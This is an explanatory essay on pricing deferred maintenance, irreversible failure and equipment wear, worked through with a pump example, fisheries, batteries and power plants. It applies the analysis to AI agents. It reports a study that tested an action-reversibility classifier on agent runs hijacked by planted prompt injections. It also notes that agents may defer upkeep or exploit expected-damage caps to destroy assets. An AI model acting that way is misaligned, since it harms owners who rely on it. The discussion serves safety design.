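One cause is a long-running shortage of money. The Defense Department estimates its routine maintenance needs with a model based on the type, size and location of its buildings. In 2014 it set a goal of funding at least 90 percent of the estimated need, but the Army, Navy and Air Force have generally requested about 80 percent. Minot received 40 percent on average from 2021 to 2025. The base is also short of labor. In August 2024 it needed 313 maintenance staff and had 247 available for work.

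Underfunded routine maintenance cannot directly explain most of the increase. The department requested nearly $20 billion for maintenance, restoration and modernization in 2025. Even if all of that had been for routine maintenance and covered 80 percent of the need, the shortfall would have been $5 billion a year, or $25 billion over five years, while the backlog grew by $148 billion. The rest must have other causes, which could include postponed replacements, spreading damage, higher building costs and changes in what the department counts.

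Changes in how the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's landlord, counts its repair backlog probably explain much of the backlog's growth. FEDweek's *Deferred maintenance taking a toll on federal buildings says GSA* gives a backlog of $3.1 billion for fiscal year 2022. GSA's figure exceeded $17 billion by March 2025, according to GAO, and $25.8 billion by June 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Federal Building Selloff Faces $26 Billion Repair Hole* (2026). According to FEDweek, GSA has said that stopping the growth would take a little over $1.6 billion a year. If the backlog had grown by that amount each year, it would have risen by about $6 billion since 2022, but the reported increase is more than $22 billion. The Public Buildings Reform Board, another federal body, puts the total at $50 billion, according to The Real Deal's *Fed real estate portfolio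 needs nearly 26b in maintenance* (2026).

The loss from putting off a repair depends on how long the owner waits and how hard the equipment runs, and a backlog reflects neither, even if it is measured perfectly. A worn pump adds 50 to its owner's backlog whether the overhaul waits a week or a year, and whether the pump runs gently, at a loss of 5 a week, or hard, at a loss of 23.5. An owner with a limited budget needs the weekly losses to decide which repairs to do first.

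A backlog may also include buildings that the owner plans to get rid of. Repairs to these buildings can still have value, unlike repairs to a pump that is about to be scrapped. GSA is trying to sell property, and The Real Deal reports that the poor condition of many buildings is hindering sales.

### Does a dollar deferred cost several later?

GAO says that premature replacement can be "significantly more expensive" than maintenance on schedule, but it doesn't say how many times more. This supports a weaker version of the common claim that every dollar of repair put off now costs several dollars later.

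The same pump gives very different multiples depending on which costs are compared. Replacing a failed pump costs four times as much as overhauling a worn one. But if the owner waits only a week and runs the pump gently, the expected cost rises from 50 to 55, or 1.1 times the amount deferred. If the owner waits until the pump fails, it rises to 150, or 3 times the amount deferred, because the extra weeks of service offset part of the replacement cost. If the owner will scrap the pump within 16 weeks, deferral saves money. A multiple measured on one asset therefore can't be applied to another without knowing the cost of failure, its probability and how long the owner needs the asset.

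Public backlogs don't give a reliable multiple either. Dividing the Defense Department's $148 billion increase by the $25 billion shortfall gives about 6, but this assumes the shortfall caused the whole increase, including any part that comes from construction prices or new ways of counting. The Minot parking area is also inconclusive, because the $3.5 million spent on patches has to be weighed against the benefit of postponing an expensive replacement. Officials told GAO that "in some cases" keeping aging facilities going costs more in the long run than it saves. GAO also warns that the eight bases it contacted do not represent military bases in general.

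### How deferral comes to look free

Suppose a manager will leave in 16 weeks and answers only for output and bills until then. This manager has no more reason to preserve the worn pump than if it were going to be scrapped at the end of that time. An overhaul costs 50 and brings in less than 50 before the manager leaves, so the manager puts it off. The owner, who will need the pump for years, loses about 56 on average over the 16 weeks, even if the manager runs the pump gently and replaces it at once if it fails. This is a calculated example and isn't evidence of how real managers behave. An AI agent whose task ends before the pump is likely to fail has the same incentive to put off the overhaul.

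A budget can have the same effect on someone who stays. If the owner overhauls the pump and then runs it gently, the week's accounts show 10 − 50 = −40. If the owner waits and the pump survives, the accounts show 10. Deferral seems to save 50 but actually costs 5. The US Treasury Department likewise omits deferred maintenance from both the government's net cost and the liabilities on its balance sheet.

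The pump's owner could solve the problem by recording a liability equal to the cost of restoring the pump to good condition, which is 0 for a good pump, 50 for a worn one and 200 for a failed one. Paying for an overhaul would then cancel a liability of 50, so putting it off would no longer look like a saving. Over a week, a worn pump has a 0.05 chance of adding 150 to the liability, an expected 7.5, while an overhauled pump has a 0.05 chance of adding 50, an expected 2.5. The accounts would therefore also show the average cost of a week's deferral, which is the difference of 5. The liability works here because the cost of restoring the pump equals its loss of relative value.

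Buildings are harder to value. The Federal Accounting Standards Advisory Board (FASAB), which sets the government's accounting rules, accepts that deferred maintenance is a cost but considers it "not sufficiently measurable" to go into the main accounts, so agencies report the backlog as supplementary information. The estimates of $25.8 billion and $50 billion for federal buildings suggest that FASAB's objection is serious. FASAB also requires agencies to describe how they rank repairs and what they considered in deciding which conditions are acceptable.

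Those disclosures may not reach the people who set the budget. GAO has recommended that the Department of Energy use its budget materials to give Congress more information about its backlog, including how much of that work its mission depends on. Congress can also cause delays, because it must approve any GSA repair project that costs about $4 million or more. GSA's head, Ed Forst, says these delays often push repairs aside and raise their cost, according to The Real Deal.

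## How should a failure that cannot be undone be priced?

A failure that cannot be undone costs the owner everything the system would still have earned. Until now, the pump's owner could limit that loss by buying another pump for 200. Now suppose the maker has gone out of business and no other pump will fit. An overhaul still costs 50, so gentle running with prompt overhauls still earns 7.5 a week indefinitely, but a failure would end that income permanently.

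An endless income is worth roughly the weekly amount divided by the weekly discount rate. At 0.1 percent a week (a discount factor of about 0.999, or about 5 percent a year), losing the pump means a total loss of 7.5/0.001 = 7,500. At 0.2 percent a week, the loss is 3,750, although the pump is the same. With no discounting, the total is infinite, and relative values give no finite value for the loss.

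A worn pump is worth 50 less than a good one, so its failure costs about 7,450 at the lower rate. Putting off the overhaul for a week then becomes much more expensive:

| The worn pump's extra week | Price of deferral if a new pump costs 200 | Price of deferral if failure is final |
|---|---|---|
| Run gently | 5 | about 370 |
| Leave idle | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Run hard | 23.5 | about 1,480 |

When a new pump was available, an owner waiting for a crew did best to keep the worn pump running gently. With no replacement available, the owner should switch it off. Running the pump gently for a week brings in 10 but carries a 0.05 chance of losing it, so this is worthwhile only if the loss is below 200.

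The wear charges for a good pump stay at 2.5 for a gentle week and 10 for a hard one, because an immediate overhaul still undoes the damage. The 7,450 matters only in weeks when a worn pump keeps running.

Even when the penalty for failure is high, an overhaul can cost too much to be worthwhile. Each overhaul gives the pump about 20 more weeks of gentle running, in which it earns 200. At a discount rate of 0.1 percent, the owner should stop overhauling the pump once an overhaul costs more than about 190. The failure of a worn pump would then lose the owner a little under 200, which is all the pump would still have earned.

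### When it pays to destroy the system

Discounting can make it best to use a system up. If the pump can't be overhauled or replaced, it is best to run a good pump hard whenever the weekly discount factor is below about 0.92. At 0.90, running it hard and then gently is worth 94, as before, while running it gently throughout is worth 90. The first plan delivers only 270 over the pump's life, compared with 400, but more of it comes early. At 0.99, running it gently throughout is clearly better, at 308 against 227.

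Offering the overhaul again doesn't help an impatient owner. An owner whose discount factor is below about 0.95 won't pay 50 for an overhaul and lets the pump fail for good.

A weekly discount factor of 0.92 makes output a year away worth about 1 percent of output today. Few firms discount the future that steeply, but a designer could make a learning agent do so by accident. If the agent acts every hour and its discount factor is 0.999 an hour, the weekly factor is 0.999^168, or about 0.85, and the agent would run a good pump hard and never overhaul it.

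Colin Clark of the University of British Columbia found the same effect in fisheries. In a 1973 article in *Science*, he argued that a company with sole rights to a living resource "might actually prefer extermination to conservation" if it wanted the most profit. For example, if a stock of fish would sell for 100 and grows by at most 3 percent a year, the owner can take 3 a year forever, or sell the whole stock and earn 5 a year by banking the money at 5 percent. Sole ownership therefore doesn't protect the fish, even though the owner bears the whole loss.

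That calculation assumes that profit rises in proportion to the catch. Cropper (1988), in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, studied the case in which each extra fish caught brings in less than the last. In that case, when the discount rate exceeds the species' growth potential, extinction is the best plan only if the stock starts small, and a large enough stock can be safe.

Cropper also found that fishing a species to extinction can be the more profitable choice even when the discount rate isn't high. Some species have a minimum viable population, below which deaths outnumber births. Just above that level, the stock grows so slowly that large profits are very far off and their discounted value is close to zero. Catching the remaining fish is then worth more than waiting for the stock to recover, provided that fishing is still profitable below the minimum.

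The opposite argument is that fishing gets more expensive as fish get scarcer. The University of Washington's *Contrarian approach could mean more fish* (2007) describes a reply to Clark by Quentin Grafton, Tom Kompas and Ray Hilborn, who examined two tuna populations, a prawn and the orange roughy. They concluded that fishing loses money long before a stock is gone, and that the most profitable stock is larger than the one that gives the biggest sustainable catch. At the most profitable stock size, boats needed 20 to 30 percent less effort to land a catch that was the same or slightly smaller.

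But Cropper's result shows that rising costs save a species only if they stop the fishing before the population falls below its viable minimum. The pump lacks even this protection, because a worn pump delivers as much as a good one until the week it fails.

### What it is worth to wait for news

These prices assume that the owner knows what the system will earn. The owner will often learn more later, but can't use that knowledge if the system is gone. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974, as did Claude Henry, that this gives an extra reason to avoid an irreversible step. Economists call the value of being able to use later knowledge quasi-option value.

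A plant has a worn pump that nobody can overhaul or replace. If the plant stays open, the pump will deliver output worth 200 on average before it fails. The plant has an even chance of closing, in which case it will have no use for the pump. The owner will hear the decision next week. An outside customer offers a rush job that would certainly destroy the pump. The job pays 150 this week or 120 next week. For simplicity, there is no discounting, and the pump stands idle if the owner waits.

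| Plan | Expected earnings |
|---|---|
| Take the job now | 150 |
| Wait, but choose next week without the news | 120 |
| Wait, and choose next week with the news | 160 |

Without the news, the owner who waits will compare an expected 100 from keeping the pump with 120 from the job, and take the job. With the news, the owner will keep the pump if the plant stays open, for 200, and take the job if it closes, for 120. The average is 160. Quasi-option value is the difference that the news makes to an owner who has waited, 160 − 120 = 40. In general,

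quasi-option value = E[max(keep, use)] − max(E[keep], E[use]),

where E stands for the expected value. The owner hears the news either way but can act on it only if the pump still exists.

Quasi-option value is never negative, because choosing the best response to each piece of news is at least as good as making one choice before any news arrives. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, prove this for a choice between developing and preserving wild land, without assuming that the owner dislikes risk. The OECD says that quasi-option value requires irreversibility, uncertainty and a chance to learn.

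Quasi-option value is easily confused with the option value that Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck define in finance, which is the gain from being able to wait, compared with the best now-or-never choice. For the pump, that gain is 160 − 150 = 10. *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) shows how the two measures are related and gives a decision rule for each. With quasi-option value, the owner compares the job's now-or-never advantage, 150 − 100 = 50, with the 40 from learning plus the 20 from being able to take the job next week instead of never. Since 60 is more than 50, the owner should wait.

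The penalty for destroying the pump this week should therefore be 160. A designer who uses average forecasts would set it at 120, and the agent would then take the job for 150. If the designer's model accounts for the coming news, the model already produces 160, and adding 40 would count the same benefit twice.

Fisher and Hanemann apply the idea to a wild relative of corn from a remote part of Jalisco, Mexico, that might allow farmers to grow corn as a perennial. In their partly hypothetical figures, developing the land has expected future benefits of $3.111 billion, compared with $0.763 billion for preserving it. Quasi-option value is still $0.328 billion, so development should go ahead only if its immediate benefits exceed those of preservation by more than this amount.

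Their model assumes that the owner learns the same amount whether or not the land is developed. This makes sense for the corn, because the knowledge comes from plant research. It is less plausible for machines, since owners often learn how fast a pump wears by running it. An agent that leaves a machine idle to keep its options open may have no better information next year.

### Prices or limits?

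If the failure has a finite price, an agent will risk it for a large enough payment. At a price of 7,450, running the worn, irreplaceable pump gently for a week has an expected cost of 372.5, so the agent would do it for a customer who offered 400. That is the right decision if 7,450 covers the whole loss, but it may be wrong if the failure could also flood a neighbor's cellar or if the agent has overestimated the payment.

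An infinite penalty rules out such deals, but it also rules out almost every other option. A crew can crack a pump's casing during an overhaul, and an idle pump can seize. If every option carries some chance of permanent failure, every option scores minus infinity, and the agent has no reason to prefer a one-in-a-million risk to a 50% risk.

Maintenance engineers often handle the most serious failures outside the cost calculation. *Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (Nowlan and Heap, 1978), a report sponsored by the US Defense Department, presents a decision diagram for choosing maintenance tasks that separates failures that threaten safety from those that only cost money. A task that addresses a purely financial failure has to pay for itself. When safety is at stake, the task has to bring the risk down to an acceptable level, and if no task can, the equipment has to be redesigned. If new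 pumps were available and an overhaul cost 120, an owner counting only money would let worn pumps fail. But if a failing pump could scald a worker, the owner would have to overhaul them anyway.

Somebody still has to decide what level of risk is acceptable. A constrained MDP makes this decision explicit. It gives the agent a reward *r* and a separate measure of damage *c*, and asks for the policy that

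maximizes E[Σ *r*] subject to E[Σ *c*] ≤ *d*,

where the sums run over the weeks of the task and *d* is the cap. If *c* is 1 in the week of a final failure and 0 otherwise, the cap is a limit on the probability of losing the pump.

Suppose a worn pump can't be replaced, a crew can't reach it for four weeks, and the owner caps the chance of failure at 10 percent. The agent can run the pump gently for two of the weeks, with a 9.75 percent chance of failure and an expected output of 19.5, but must leave it idle for the other two. If the owner set a penalty for losing the pump instead of a cap, the agent should run it in all four weeks when the penalty is below 200 and leave it idle throughout when the penalty is above 200, so a penalty wouldn't produce the two-week compromise.

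The compromise is bad for this owner. The agent earns 19.5 by taking a risk with an expected loss of about 730. Each extra percentage point of permitted risk would add 2 to output, so setting the cap at this level amounts to valuing the pump at 200, when it is worth 7,450. An owner who had worked out that value would have set the cap at zero. Caps are easier to defend where nobody trusts the estimate of the loss, as with injuries, but the level chosen still needs a justification.

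A cap on expected damage also lets the agent do damage on purpose. If the owner of ten pumps allows one expected failure, the agent can destroy one pump and stay within the cap. Renewing the cap lets the risk accumulate. If the crew never comes and the owner renews the 10 percent cap every four weeks, the chance of losing the pump can reach 74 percent within a year.

Tail-risk measures put extra weight on the worst outcomes. One common measure, conditional value at risk, averages the results in the worst cases, such as the worst 5 percent. Yasuno (2026), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Condition-Based Maintenance of Multi-Pump Equipment*, trains an agent to estimate the whole spread of possible returns instead of only the average. The designer can then choose how much weight to give to bad outcomes. Yasuno compares safety-first, balanced and cost-efficient strategies, and reports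 that safety-first had the best return on investment, 3.91, but required 31 percent more spending. The reward also subtracts the probability of failure multiplied by a weight. Because this weight is finite, the designer still has to set it correctly.

The irreplaceable worn pump shows how a tail measure can go wrong. The pump has a 5 percent chance of failing in a gentle week and a 20 percent chance in a hard week. In the worst 5 percent of cases it fails either way, but hard running has delivered 4 more by then. An agent scored only on those cases would prefer to leave the pump idle, but would run it hard if it had to run it.

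### Sorting an agent's actions by whether they can be undone

Software agents rarely have failure rates or repair bills to calculate with. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, published in November, propose sorting agents' actions into five classes instead:

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing has changed | Act freely |
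| R1, restorable | The earlier state is on record, the agent can put it back, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A further action gives an acceptable result at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act alone |

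The class can depend on the details of a request, and an unrecognized request counts as R4. Earlier work also tries to discourage irreversible changes. For example, the relative reachability penalty penalizes an agent for cutting off states it could otherwise reach. Waghmare and Sufi contribute a shared vocabulary and a working classifier. They labeled 536 tools that agents can call through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to software.

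The classifier was tested on 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model. Some runs contained planted instructions meant to hijack the agent. In 29 runs, the attack succeeded and could be traced to a particular action. With the classifier, the agent would have stopped to ask before all 29 of these actions, compared with 18 under a simple rule of asking before any change. All 11 extra catches depend on treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak. In 1,209 ordinary runs, the agent would have asked 1,904 times with the classifier and 1,895 times with the simple rule. Nobody answered these requests, so the test can't show whether the system prevents harm.

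The labels are uncertain. Sufi reviewed a sample of them, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Of the 148 tools he rated, 75 kept their draft class and 67 moved to a more serious one.

Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether actions could be undone. Closing a browser tab with unsaved text in a simple text box was reversible in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Restoring a file from a saved copy recovered the original but erased any work a colleague had added since. An undo can therefore do more damage the longer the owner waits, much as a problem can get worse when its repair is deferred.

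A class describes what happens when a request succeeds as intended. It doesn't measure how much is lost or how likely the loss is, and Waghmare and Sufi say it should not replace a judgment of severity. It isn't obvious which class a week of running the pump belongs in. The request only moves water, so the wear might not count. If it does, the week belongs in R3, which covers damage to a physical object that a crew has to repair. The agent would then have to ask permission every week, and gentle and hard running would get the same class.

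A more serious gap is irreversible loss that builds up in small steps. If a database has ten copies, deleting one can be undone because nine remain. But an agent can repeat this until only one copy is left, and a single disk fault would then destroy the data permanently. A rule applied to each request separately won't detect this unless it also checks how many copies remain. The irreplaceable worn pump has the same problem. It has a 95 percent chance of surviving any one week of gentle use, but it will probably fail within 14 weeks.

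Waghmare and Sufi's system does track one sequence of actions. Once an agent has read data, any later action that could send data outside moves up to R4, unless the destination is on an approved list. They don't describe a running total of small losses.

If the wear charge for each step equals the fall in value that the step causes, the charges for a thousand small steps add up to the whole fall in value from the first state to the last, leaving discounting aside. This works only if nobody rounds the small charges down to zero.

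The pre-approved budget for R2 actions could hold such a total, but Waghmare and Sufi's replay did not use one. A budget of 25 in wear charges would let an agent run a good pump gently for ten weeks, or hard for two, before it had to ask for approval. The owner would also have to carry the total over between tasks, since an agent with a fresh budget for every task could still wear the pump out.

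## What happens when wear is given the wrong price?

The deduction for wear can be fairly far from its correct value without changing how the agent runs a good pump. Let *c* be the amount that the designer deducts each time the pump goes from good to worn. With a good pump, the agent's expected score is 10 − 0.05*c* in a gentle week, 14 − 0.20*c* in a hard week and 0 in an idle one. The correct *c* is 50, the value of a good pump relative to a worn one, but gentle running scores highest for any *c* between about 27 and 200. Below 27 the agent runs the pump hard, and above 200 it leaves the pump idle.

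This assumes that the owner overhauls every worn pump at once. If the agent also decides when to overhaul, and *c* is its credit for doing so, the charge has to be more accurate. Overhauling a worn pump and then running it gently scores −50 + *c* + 10 − 0.05*c*. Running the worn pump gently without an overhaul scores 10 − 0.05(200 − *c*), if the designer correctly values a failed pump at 200 less than a good one. The two scores are equal when *c* is about 44, and the overhaul scores lower when *c* is below that.

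| Charge *c* | Agent only sets the pace | Agent also decides on overhauls |
|---|---|---|
| Below 27 | Runs hard, earns 4 a week | Runs hard until worn, then gently until failure, earns 2.8 |
| 27 to 44 | Runs gently, earns 7.5 | Runs gently until failure, earns 5 |
| 44 to 200 | Runs gently, earns 7.5 | Runs gently and overhauls promptly, earns 7.5 |
| Above 200 | Leaves the pump idle, earns 0 | Leaves the pump idle, earns 0 |

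A charge 11 percent too low therefore stops the overhauls, while a charge three times too high does no harm. But if the charge is high enough to change the agent's behavior, the owner loses everything the pump could have earned.

The pump tolerates errors in the price of wear partly because it has only three settings, so a small error can leave the choice of setting unchanged. A battery's operator can choose almost any rate of use, so even a small error changes the battery's use a little. Small errors should still lose little money, because near the best rate of use, the extra revenue from using the battery slightly more almost equals the cost of the extra wear.

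### How batteries age, and the usual charge

A grid battery can make money by charging when electricity is cheap and discharging when it is expensive. Its storage capacity fades with use (cycle aging) and with time (calendar aging). The operator has some control over both, since calendar aging depends on the battery's temperature and how full it is.

Cycle aging depends heavily on cycle depth, the share of the battery's storage capacity that it discharges and then recharges. *Optimal Regulation Response of Batteries Under Cycle Aging Mechanisms* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a small lithium-ion cell that can deliver 35 kilowatt-hours over its life in cycles of 10 percent depth, but only 3.5 kilowatt-hours in cycles of 100 percent depth. A flat charge per unit of energy therefore underprices deep cycles relative to shallow ones.

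Real batteries rarely go through neat cycles, so engineers use rainflow counting, a method from the study of metal fatigue, to find the cycles in an irregular record. They first list the points at which the battery switched between charging and discharging. Then they take four consecutive points and compare the three swings between them. If the middle swing is no larger than either of its neighbors, they count it as a full cycle, delete its two end points and start again. Otherwise, they move one point along. When no full cycles remain, they count each remaining swing as half a cycle.

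Suppose a battery's charge goes from 20 percent to 90, down to 60, up to 70 and down to 30. The first four points contain no full cycle, because the middle swing of 30 is larger than the last swing of 10. In the last four points, the swing from 60 to 70 is smaller than both its neighbors, so it counts as a full cycle of depth 10. Deleting it leaves a half cycle up from 20 to 90 and a half cycle down from 90 to 30. The method therefore treats the two discharges, of 30 and 40 points, as one discharge of 60 with a short interruption. If damage rises with the square of depth, the single discharge does 44 percent more damage than the two separate discharges would.

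A stress function, Φ, then converts depth into damage. The share of the battery's life lost is

Σ Φ(depth of each full cycle) + ½ Σ Φ(depth of each half cycle).

*End-to-End Battery Dispatch with Exact Rainflow Degradation* (Safarzadeh Ravajiri, Drgoňa and colleagues, 2026) uses Φ(δ) = 0.000524 × δ^2.03 for one common type of lithium-ion battery, where δ is the depth as a fraction. With this function, the cycles in the record above use up about 0.022 percent of the battery's life, or roughly $2.25 of a $10,000 battery.

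Rainflow counting makes it harder to model a battery as an MDP. The damage from discharging a little further depends on where the present cycle began, so the state has to include earlier turning points as well as the present level of charge.

Designers usually charge for battery wear by multiplying the lost life by the battery's price, as in the $2.25 figure. The simplest version divides the purchase price by the loss of storage capacity that the owner will accept before retiring the battery. If a battery costs $1,000 and the owner will retire it after a 20 percent loss, the charge is $50 per percentage point. *Averaging favors MPC* (2025) uses a similar charge based on energy. Its home battery costs €4,000, has a resale value of €400 and is under warranty for 42,690 kilowatt-hours of discharge, so the charge is about 8.4 cents per kilowatt-hour. This version also ignores cycle depth.

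### The right damage at the wrong price

Kumtepeli, Hesse and colleagues (2024), in *Depreciation Cost is a Poor Proxy for Revenue Lost to Aging*, tested the usual charge in a way that separated the price of damage from the amount. They simulated a battery that trades electricity until it has lost 20 percent of its storage capacity. Each day, the controller planned the next seven days in 15-minute steps. It used the same aging model as the simulated battery, so it knew exactly how much damage each plan would do. Kumtepeli and colleagues then multiplied the usual charge by a range of weights and compared the revenue over the battery's whole life.

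Revenue peaked when the charge for wear had a weight of about 6 without interest, and about 3 with interest at 5 percent a year. The usual weight of 1 therefore made the controller wear out the battery too quickly in both cases, even though it forecast the damage perfectly. Kumtepeli and colleagues give an example in which a poorly matched charge can lose 30 to 50 percent of the profit.

They also varied the weights on the two kinds of aging separately. With the weight on calendar aging held at 1 and no interest, the best weight on cycle aging was 16. With the weight on cycle aging held at 1, the best weight on calendar aging was 10. A designer who corrects only one weight therefore has to overcorrect it to make up for the other.

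The best common weight was close to the battery's lifetime revenue divided by its purchase price. If a $1,000 battery will earn $6,000 while it loses 20 points of storage capacity, each point earns $300 on average. A trade that brings in $100 and uses up a point looks profitable at the usual charge of $50, but it replaces later trades worth about $300. *The Economic End of Life of Electrochemical Energy Storage* (2018) describes its similar figure as a required benefit instead of a cost, meaning that the operator should use up battery life only for trades that earn at least that much.

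An operator can't know a battery's lifetime revenue in advance, so Kumtepeli and colleagues also tried estimating the weight during operation. After each day's plan, the controller divided revenue by aging and set the weight from the average of these ratios over the past year. It found a reasonable weight within a week. Lifetime profit was €1,528.9 per kilowatt-hour of storage capacity, compared with €1,529.3 for the best fixed weight.

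Kumtepeli and colleagues say that the method works "if (and only if)" recent revenue predicts future revenue well and the battery ages slowly and smoothly. The method also needs reliable price forecasts. The first condition was probably easy to meet in their simulation because they used only one year of market prices. They also turned negative prices into positive ones to keep the calculation manageable, so the exact weights may not apply to a real market.

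Few researchers have studied the price of battery wear as carefully as the wear itself. According to *Robust and learning-augmented algorithms for degradation-aware battery optimization*, almost all the work it reviews concentrates on modeling degradation accurately while keeping the calculation manageable. Researchers usually set the price by trying a range of values or by using a stand-in, such as the battery's cost divided by its useful capacity. The paper names only two exceptions, which both estimate the price from past revenue and degradation.

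The size of the penalty for wear has a large effect on behavior. In *Intraday Battery Dispatch for Hybrid Renewable Energy Assets* (2025), raising the weight on a penalty for deep cycles from zero increased a battery's expected life from about 5 years to about 12.

A mathematical guarantee doesn't remove this problem. Xu and colleagues propose a simple rule for a battery that helps keep the grid's frequency steady. Under the rule, the battery follows the grid operator's instructions until its charge has swung across a set range, then goes no further. They prove that the gap between this rule and a controller with perfect knowledge of the future has a fixed limit, however long the battery operates. But the width of the range depends on the price of new cells. With the stress function above, doubling that price roughly halves the range. The proof takes the price as given, so the guarantee doesn't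 cover losses from using the wrong price.

### Does replacement cost need a weight?

Safarzadeh Ravajiri and colleagues disagree that the charge for wear needs a weight. They train a neural network to schedule home batteries one day at a time, using exact rainflow counting. They convert damage into dollars using the battery's replacement cost, so they call the sum of energy costs and wear "a true total cost" and say that nobody needs to tune the balance between them.

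Their experiment supports using an accurate damage model. Over ten test days, a controller with a flat charge for discharged energy caused $1.29 of wear, while the network trained on exact rainflow counting caused $0.62. The same network trained on a simplified wear curve caused $0.15, but it missed so many profitable trades that its total cost was $31.50, compared with $29.63 for the network trained on rainflow counting.

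The experiment doesn't test whether replacement cost is the right price for wear, because the network learned from that price, the totals use it too, and the batteries never reach the end of their lives. If the true cost of wear were more than about five times the replacement cost, the overcautious network would have a lower total cost than the one with the exact damage model. In Kumtepeli and colleagues' simulation without interest, the weight of 6 is above that level, but the weight of 3 is not.

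Which charge is right depends largely on what the owner does when the battery wears out. Consider a $1,000 battery that the owner will retire after it loses 20 points of storage capacity, and leave interest aside:

| | Light use | Hard use |
|---|---|---|
| Points lost each year, including calendar aging | 2 | 4 |
| Revenue each year | $400 | $600 |
| Battery life | 10 years | 5 years |
| Revenue over one battery's life | $4,000 | $3,000 |
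| Yearly profit if the owner always buys another | $300 | $400 |

An owner who will never buy another battery should use this one lightly, and pricing wear at $200 a point ($4,000 divided by 20) favors light use. The usual price of $50 a point favors hard use, which is right for an owner who replaces each battery as soon as it wears out, because making one battery last longer also delays the revenue from the next.

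Kumtepeli and colleagues maximize the revenue from a single battery and give no value to what comes after it. Their weight of 6 therefore suits an owner who can't replace the battery. But an owner whose battery earns six times its price would presumably want another one, and for that owner the charge should be based on something close to the replacement cost. The pump's charge similarly equals the cost of an overhaul because an overhaul is always available.

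Safarzadeh Ravajiri and colleagues' charge is therefore right for owners who will replace the battery promptly at the assumed price. Kumtepeli and colleagues also express their charge in money, so using dollars isn't what makes the first charge correct. If new batteries will be cheaper by the time the owner needs one, the charge should be lower than today's price implies. Interest also matters. *Power System Dispatch with Marginal Degradation Cost of Battery Storage* (He, Kar and colleagues, 2019) derives a charge that changes over the battery's life, partly because money today is worth more than money later and partly because the battery's condition declines.

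The moving-average method works for only one of the two owners in the table. If the controller begins with hard use, it will measure revenue of $150 for each point lost. Light use scores better at that charge, so the controller will switch to it, measure $200, and stay there. Light use is best for an owner with only one battery, but it costs the owner who replaces batteries $100 a year.

### Power plants and damage that appears later

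A battery's operator can measure how much storage capacity remains, but damage in a coal or gas plant may stay hidden for years. Many of these plants were meant to run steadily, but operators now start, stop and adjust them more often (engineers call this cycling), partly to make room for wind and solar power.

Each start heats thick metal parts unevenly, which stresses them. Repeated stress causes fatigue, which leads to cracks. Steady heat and pressure also cause creep, a slow change in the metal's shape. Together, creep and fatigue can make a part fail much earlier than either would alone. Kumar (2020), in *Update of Reliability and Cost Impacts of Flexible Generation on Fossil-fueled Generators*, describes an older plant in which creep has already used up 40 to 80 percent of the design life. If the operator starts the plant 50 times a year instead of three to six, parts may begin to fail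 within two to six years. The first year's accounts could therefore make the extra starts look almost free.

In *Power Plant Cycling Costs*, Kumar, Besuner and colleagues (2012) call these costs "often latent" and say that operators and electricity traders don't clearly recognize them. Their report for the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory estimates what a start costs in maintenance and replacement parts. They based the estimates on studies of several hundred generating units by their employer, the engineering consultancy Intertek APTECH.

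They used each unit's hourly output to estimate its damage, then used regression to find how yearly spending rose with damage. They left out costs unrelated to how the plant runs, such as building upkeep. They checked their estimates against temperature records, maintenance orders and staff interviews, which also helped them divide the cost among components. The cost of one more start is the extra maintenance it requires plus the cost of doing future overhauls sooner.

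To find a lower bound, they forced the regression to use different costs for a start and watched how much worse it fitted the records. The bound is the point at which chance alone can no longer explain the poorer fit. The medians for each type of plant, in 2011 dollars for each megawatt of generating capacity, are:

| Type of plant | Hot start | Warm start | Cold start | Typical change in output |
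|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small coal | 94 | 157 | 147 | 3.34 |
| Large coal | 59 | 65 | 105 | 2.45 |
| Supercritical coal (very high pressure) | 54 | 64 | 104 | 1.96 |
| Gas combined cycle (gas and steam turbines) | 35 | 55 | 79 | 0.64 |
| Large gas turbine | 32 | 126 | 103 | 1.59 |
| Gas turbine derived from aircraft engines | 19 | 24 | 32 | 0.63 |
| Gas-fired steam | 36 | 58 | 75 | 1.92 |

A start is hot, warm or cold depending on how long the plant has been off. For a small coal unit, a start is warm after 4 to 24 hours off. At $105 a megawatt, a cold start of a 500-megawatt coal unit costs $52,500 in wear, not counting fuel or the cost of later breakdowns. The table isn't precise, since a warm start of a small coal unit appears to cost more than a cold one. Costs also vary widely among units of the same type. For small coal units, the middle half of the lower bounds on the cost of a cold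 start runs from $87 to $286 a megawatt.

Some of the figures may be too low because operators had treated the plants gently. Supercritical coal units, for example, look cheap to start, but the ones in the sample hadn't cycled much. Kumar and colleagues also assume that future cycling will stay at or below 75 percent of its past level, because the cost of each start rises if cycling increases sharply. An agent that used the table to justify many more starts would therefore make the table's prices outdated.

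Intertek APTECH kept its upper bounds confidential, but Jordan and Venkataraman (2012), in *Analysis of Cycling Costs in Western Wind and Solar Integration Study*, published totals based on them. They applied the lower-bound and upper-bound prices to a simulation of the western North American grid. At the lower bound, cycling cost almost $150 million a year more with wind and solar power at 30 percent than with no renewable energy. At the upper bound, it cost over $450 million more. The added cost reduced the value of the renewable energy by at most 2.4 percent, so cycling costs mattered little to the system as a whole, though they could be significant for a single plant.

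The threefold range shows how uncertain the price of a start is. Jordan and Venkataraman added the wear costs after the simulation had chosen which plants to run, so the range doesn't show how a different price would change the schedule. They expect the true costs would be lower if the schedule took wear into account.

An older study at Northern States Power, an American utility, tested how errors in the price of wear affect decisions. Kumar and colleagues report that it used a typical five-day working week in which the utility had to decide which small coal units to run and how much power to buy. Errors of about 50 percent in either direction cost little. With larger errors, a price that was too low did far more harm than one that was too high.

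The results for the pump partly match those for the utility. A wear charge that is 50 percent too low makes the agent run the pump hard, while one that is 50 percent too high changes nothing. But a very high charge is worse for the pump's owner than a very low one, because the pump stands idle and nothing replaces its output, whereas the utility could buy power elsewhere. Which error is safer therefore depends on whether the owner has another source of output.

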